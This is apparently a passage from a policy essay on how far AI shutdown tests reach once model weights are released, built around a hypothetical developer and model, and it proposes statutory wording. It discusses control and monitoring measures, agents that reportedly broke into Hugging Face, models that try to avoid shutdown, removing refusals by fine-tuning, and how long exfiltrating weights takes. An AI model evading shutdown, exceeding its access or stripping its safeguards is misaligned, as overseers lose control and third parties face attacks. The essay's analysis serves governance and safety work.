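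A regulator with the power to approve releases could also let Larkfield offer Heron as a service first and allow publication only after, say, six months without a serious incident. During those months Larkfield could still turn Heron off. The FRONTIER Act's July text comes close to this, because it treats the release of weights as a separate event with its own assessment. But open-weight developers would lose much of their advantage, because six months is a long time in this field. Six months of use with Larkfield's filters in place would also reveal little about what people do with a copy that has no filters.

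## What a passed shutdown test shows and how to state its limits

A regulator deciding whether Larkfield may publish Heron would probably ask to see the company's shutdown tests. In the latest one, engineers sent the stop command and 420 copies stopped: 300 on Larkfield's own machines and 120 at its cloud partner, which had connected its systems to the procedure. This is good evidence that Larkfield can stop those 420 copies. In a press release, that would probably become "Larkfield can shut down Heron". This is a much bigger claim because it also covers copies running elsewhere, and the more of those there are, the further it goes beyond what the test showed.

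### Measuring reach by computing power

Counting copies is a crude way to measure a stop procedure's reach, because one copy may serve thousands of customers from a rack of chips while another answers a single student on a laptop. Computing power is a better measure:

reach = (computing power running controlled copies) / (computing power running all copies)

A connected partner's copies can be added to the top of the fraction, provided that the test included them.

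Suppose each copy of Heron on a server uses eight chips. Before release, Larkfield's copies use 2,400 chips, the partner's use 960, and the five on the defence ministry's closed network use 40, for a total of 3,400. Larkfield's reach is 71 percent on its own machines alone and 99 percent with the partner connected. A month after release, outsiders are running Heron and its derivatives on another 5,600 chips. This raises the total to 9,000 and lowers reach to 37 percent, although the test still stops the same copies. If half of Larkfield's own business then moves to cheaper hosts, reach drops to 24 percent.

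In practice nobody would know the figure of 5,600. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Forkast pointed out that people can mirror the model's 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines cut off from the internet. Larkfield can therefore calculate its reach only by guessing the number of outside chips. Its reach would be 76 percent with 1,000 outside chips, 25 percent with 10,000, and 3 percent with 100,000. If some hosts publish how much they use Heron, Larkfield can calculate a maximum for its reach, but never a minimum.

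Computing power isn't a perfect measure either. A compressed copy produces more answers per chip, so if outsiders mostly run compressed copies, the formula will overstate Larkfield's reach.

### What 59 successes establish

Suppose Larkfield repeats the test 59 times and it works every time. If the procedure really worked only 95 percent of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

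That is just under 5 percent, so Larkfield can claim with 95 percent confidence that the procedure works at least about 95 percent of the time. At the same confidence, claiming 99 percent reliability would take 299 trials without a failure, and claiming 99.9 percent would take 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the same engineers run all 59 trials on one afternoon with the same login, they will learn nothing about what happens when the login expires. For the same reason, stopping 300 copies with one command is closer to one trial than to 300.

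The trials also have to resemble real use. Stopping idle copies while engineers are at work is easier than stopping an agent halfway through a customer's job while the engineer on call is asleep. Some trials should therefore be unannounced, and some should use a model that is trying to avoid being shut down.

Even a perfect series of trials supports a claim only about the kind of copy that Larkfield tested. All 59 trials used copies connected to its stop command, so they provide no information about a download on somebody else's computer. With a reach of 37 percent and a success rate of 95 percent, Larkfield could expect to stop about 35 percent of the computing power running Heron. It can't make this estimate without knowing its reach.

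### Asking a thousand holders to stop

Larkfield could ask the people who hold other copies to stop them. If each of n holders complies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is pⁿ. With 100 holders who are each 99 percent likely to comply, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 1,000 such holders, it is about 1 in 23,000. For a 95 percent chance that all 1,000 comply, each would have to be about 99.995 percent likely to comply.

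Real holders don't decide independently. A frightening news report might persuade nearly all of them on the same day, while a government that told its companies to ignore an American request would cause many refusals at once. This can make full compliance much more likely than 1 in 23,000. But full compliance can't be more likely than the most reluctant holder complying, and among 1,000 strangers there is probably someone who would refuse any request to stop.

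The same numbers look much better if the goal is to stop most use. At 99 percent compliance, only about 10 of the 1,000 holders keep using the model. A few remaining copies matter far more for some dangers than for others, so a developer that relies on cooperation should say whether it expects most use to stop or all of it.

### Dangerous users and average reach

Reach is an average over all users, so a shutdown may stop a much smaller share of the most dangerous use. Suppose Heron runs on 10,000 chips and Larkfield can stop 9,000 of them, a reach of 90 percent. People planning cyberattacks use 100 of the chips. Because Larkfield monitors its own service and bans suspicious accounts, 95 of those 100 run copies it can't control. If Larkfield shut Heron down to prevent the attacks, it would stop only 5 percent of the attackers' use, despite its 90 percent reach.

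There is some reason to think that dangerous users behave this way. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, singles out "abliterated" open-weight models, which someone has modified to remove their refusals. An attacker may not even need to remove them. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploit development and offensive hacking "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

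But attackers also want a capable model, and the best ones are closed. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An attacker with a difficult target might risk a ban to use one of the American models. The two agencies still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody had directed it to do so and given it initial access. Attackers who need no more than that probably have the strongest preference for uncontrolled copies.

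### Where the test remains useful

Before release, Larkfield's test covers nearly all the computing power that runs Heron, and Larkfield knows who has the five copies it misses. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, this remains true as long as nobody steals the weights.

After release, the test still covers Larkfield's own deployment, which may be the largest single one. Some dangers exist only in that deployment. If Larkfield installs a faulty update and its agents start deleting customers' files, the downloaded copies won't have the update, so the stop command will reach every copy that does.

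A test can also measure how long a response takes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the time limits OpenAI set for its own research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A pause could therefore begin an hour after detection and still meet both limits. The monitoring covers training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and all use of its newer model Astra with tools.

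Whether an hour is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte weights file takes about 19 minutes to upload, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes take just over three hours. A shutdown that takes an hour would interrupt the second upload but not the first. A shutdown test that measures time from when an engineer types the command leaves out the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which may be most of the total.

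### Events that end a result's validity

Larkfield's result describes one version of Heron, on certain machines, on the day of the test. Several events can make it out of date:

| Event | What changes |
|---|---|
| Public release | Strangers can run copies, so Larkfield no longer knows its reach |
| Theft or leak | The same, but Larkfield may not find out for months |
| A new host or data centre | The test did not include its machines |
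| A new version or fine-tune | The model may respond differently when told to stop, or try harder to avoid it |
| New stop software or logins | Nobody has tested the procedure that engineers would now use |
| Time | Staff leave, passwords expire and the number of copies grows |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already has a place for such a list. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording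 such conditions for its models. A developer that relies on a shutdown test could add the events in the table to its list of conditions.

The Code's rule on when developers must update their reports may have a gap. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market. Other updates need only come within "a reasonable amount of time". If Larkfield publishes the same weights it has been running for a year, it arguably hasn't changed the model, so it might try to release the weights first and update the report later. The AI Office could reply that signatories may make a model available only if its risks are acceptable, and that the old assessment assumed Larkfield could still turn Heron off. That is the better reading, but adding a few words to the Code about releasing weights would settle the question.

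### What companies have promised to stop

xAI has one of the clearest shutdown clauses. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), if letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably make a risk more likely, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The word "may" makes this an option, and the clause has no time limit. It also covers only controlled copies on any natural reading, since xAI can't shut down a system on someone else's computer. The option isn't new: Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had recorded a similar one the previous November.

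OpenAI and Microsoft mention shutdown mainly when they define the risk of losing control. OpenAI's framework describes this as the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition covers every public release from the developer's point of view, including OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI surely didn't intend this, since its examples concern models that deceive people or evade their controls, and whoever holds a copy of gpt-oss can still switch it off. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) avoids the problem by defining loss of control as a model's own ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably shut it down. OpenAI's framework also commits response teams to "mitigate and contain" actual incidents if necessary, but it doesn't specify which copies the teams must be able to stop.

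According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI had also pledged to pause development if its models reached the "critical" level of danger, and several experts thought the July break-in showed that they had. In August OpenAI wrote that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this can delay the next model, but it doesn't stop the copies that customers or downloaders already use.

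Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on preventing theft of model weights, because people who have the weights may be able to remove any safeguard. Google's examples of protection against misuse include monitoring, moderating accounts and verifying users, all of which need a service that Google runs. The framework allows Google to accept weaker security for a model's weights if it decides the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. After such a release, the safeguards on Google's list would protect only the copies on its own service.

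Anthropic's policy has moved away from commitments to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that version 3 no longer ensures that the company keeps the physical ability to pause or restrict a model, and he worried that it therefore wouldn't be prepared to do so. Anthropic showed in June that it could disable two models within hours, but Mowshowitz's point is that an ability nobody has promised to maintain can disappear without anyone noticing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has also proposed letting the government "block or reverse deployments" that fail tests. A government could use that power to take down a hosted service, but not to recover weights that people have already downloaded.

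The European Code is the only one of these documents that explicitly mentions recall. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary" before they go any further. The Code uses the AI Act's definition of a recall, which only requires signatories to try to recall the model. Their duty to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them, and it doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Each strong open-weight release could therefore free some closed models from the Code's security rules, and a theft of their weights would make their shutdown tests out of date.

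*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice in the group would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Several companies have since published fuller policies, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Authority matters in a shutdown because someone must be allowed to turn off a profitable product at any hour.

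*Deployment corrections* (2023) is a better example of how to state a limit, because it makes clear that its plan isn't expected to work on downloaded models. It recommends that developers prepare to restrict or withdraw their models after launch, but it excludes open-source models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

### Evidence to gather before release

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer promise to stop the model. To claim that the model is safe, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't do much harm even in the hands of somebody the developer can't stop.

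OpenAI tried to make this case for gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open release should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore simulated such an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled team with a computing budget of at least a million dollars that could do a lot of extra training but could not build such a model from scratch.

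The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, using a web browser and data experts had helped collect, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a "High" rating means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

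The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. The hacking version never beat o3, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level even after this training, and the company published the weights.

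This is much better evidence than a test of whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, since the attackers a developer should worry about will remove the refusals first. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of what the model could do. Their training data was limited, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. The result is also getting old, because attackers in late 2026 have better tools and stronger models to learn from, while the gpt-oss weights haven't changed. Under its own framework, OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if somebody finds a better attack, but it can't withdraw published weights, so it needs to leave a margin for that attack before release.

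Because nobody can do much about open weights after release, Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on marginal risk, the danger that gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Marginal risk is reasonable to consider for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the best one available, the public ends up with a model 20 points better, though each release added only two. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

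A developer can also try to make a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strict version removed all of these, about 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the data for the last stage of training and put back the ones it judged harmless.

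Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats and made them no worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtering held up more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. No defence the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

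A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model can evidently learn a subject from half the usual data.

Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. When OpenAI's hacking version failed, it was usually because of a general weakness, such as poor time management or clumsy use of tools. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to make a better programming assistant will also make the model better at hacking.

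Suppose Larkfield's previous model scored 30 percent on a hacking test, and Heron would have scored 90 percent without filtering. Larkfield lowers that to 80 percent by removing cyberattack material from Heron's training data. The filtering has undone only a sixth of the improvement, and anyone who downloads Heron still gets a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one. That score can't support a claim that Heron is safe in uncontrolled hands, and it doesn't show how little somebody could spend to train the missing skills back in. Larkfield would need to run an attack like OpenAI's to find that out.

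### Proposed wording

A shutdown promise is easy to misread when it doesn't specify which copies it covers. An article on Representative Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, summarises the AI Kill Switch Act as a duty on companies to be able to stop "their models". Heron is Larkfield's model wherever it runs, so a reader could take "their models" to include downloaded copies.

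The wording below is this reference's own proposal, and no legislature or company has adopted it. For a statute:

1. A developer must be able to end every running copy of a covered model, and of its derivatives, on machines that the developer owns or rents. It must do so within 15 minutes of deciding to or receiving a lawful order.
2. A business that runs a covered model or a derivative for customers must be able to do the same for its own copies, whoever developed the model.
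3. A derivative is any model made from a covered model's weights by copying, fine-tuning, merging or compression, whatever the cost.
4. The developer must test its procedure every six months. It must also do so within 14 days of a public release, a suspected theft, the addition of a host or data centre, or a change to the model or the procedure.
5. After each test, the developer must report to the regulator the date, the copies stopped, the time taken, and any copies outside its control that it has found after a reasonable search.
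6. A developer does not break rule 1 by failing to stop a copy on someone else's machines. This does not reduce its duties on security, release, incident reports or liability.

Legislators would still have to decide which models to cover. They could also choose a different time limit, but 15 minutes is short enough to interrupt a 140-gigabyte upload that starts when the order arrives. Reports under rule 5 should probably be confidential, since a public list of military customers would create a new problem.

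A company's safety claim can be shorter. Before release, Larkfield's might read:

> On March 3, Larkfield took four minutes to stop all 300 copies of Heron running on its own machines and all 120 at its cloud partner. Larkfield's staff can stop both groups without anyone else's help. This claim covers versions of Heron that Larkfield has fine-tuned, but not versions made by others. Larkfield knows of five other copies, on a closed government network, which only the government can stop. The claim expires on September 3, or earlier if somebody releases or steals the weights, if Heron starts running at a new host or data centre, or if Larkfield changes the model or the stop procedure.

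After release, Larkfield would have to add: "Anyone can download Heron. Larkfield cannot stop downloaded copies and does not know how many are running."

### A leak, a partner host and a fine-tune

Suppose an employee secretly posts Heron's weights on a Monday and Larkfield finds out on Thursday. The safety claim expired on Monday by its own terms, but Larkfield kept repeating it in good faith until Thursday. Better drafting can't prevent this, although a careful reader would know that the claim depended on nobody having leaked the weights. Under the statute, Larkfield must run a new test. Heron will pass exactly as before, but the new report is useful because it must mention the leak. The words "after a reasonable search" are there because a developer that had to list only the copies it already knew about would benefit from not looking for others. Larkfield hasn't broken rule 1, but if careless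 security made the leak possible, it is still accountable for that.

In the second case, Larkfield's cloud partner opens another data centre, starts 40 copies of Heron there and forgets to connect them to the stop procedure. The next shutdown would stop 420 copies and leave 40 running. The words "or data centre" in the statute require a new test within 14 days of the site's addition, whereas a rule covering only new hosts would not, because the partner is an existing host. Rule 2 also makes the partner responsible for being able to stop the 40 copies itself. The defence ministry's five copies fall outside rule 2 because the ministry doesn't run them for customers. They appear only in Larkfield's report, and legislators who wanted more than that would need a separate rule for government users.

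SB 1047's drafting failed on fine-tunes. The bill may not have covered Larkfield's $2 million version of Heron for hospitals. Under rule 3, that version is a derivative whatever it cost, so Larkfield must be able to stop it. Egret, the stranger's fine-tune, is also a derivative, but nobody has to be able to stop it as long as it runs only on its maker's own computer. If a company starts selling access to Egret, rule 2 applies to that company. The company may not know that Egret came from Heron, so a fair regulator would tell it, give it time to connect a stop procedure, and penalise it only if it then did nothing. Wren, which Ashgrove trained on Heron's answers, isn't a derivative because it contains none of Heron's weights. Ashgrove would need a stop procedure for Wren only if it were a covered model in its own right.
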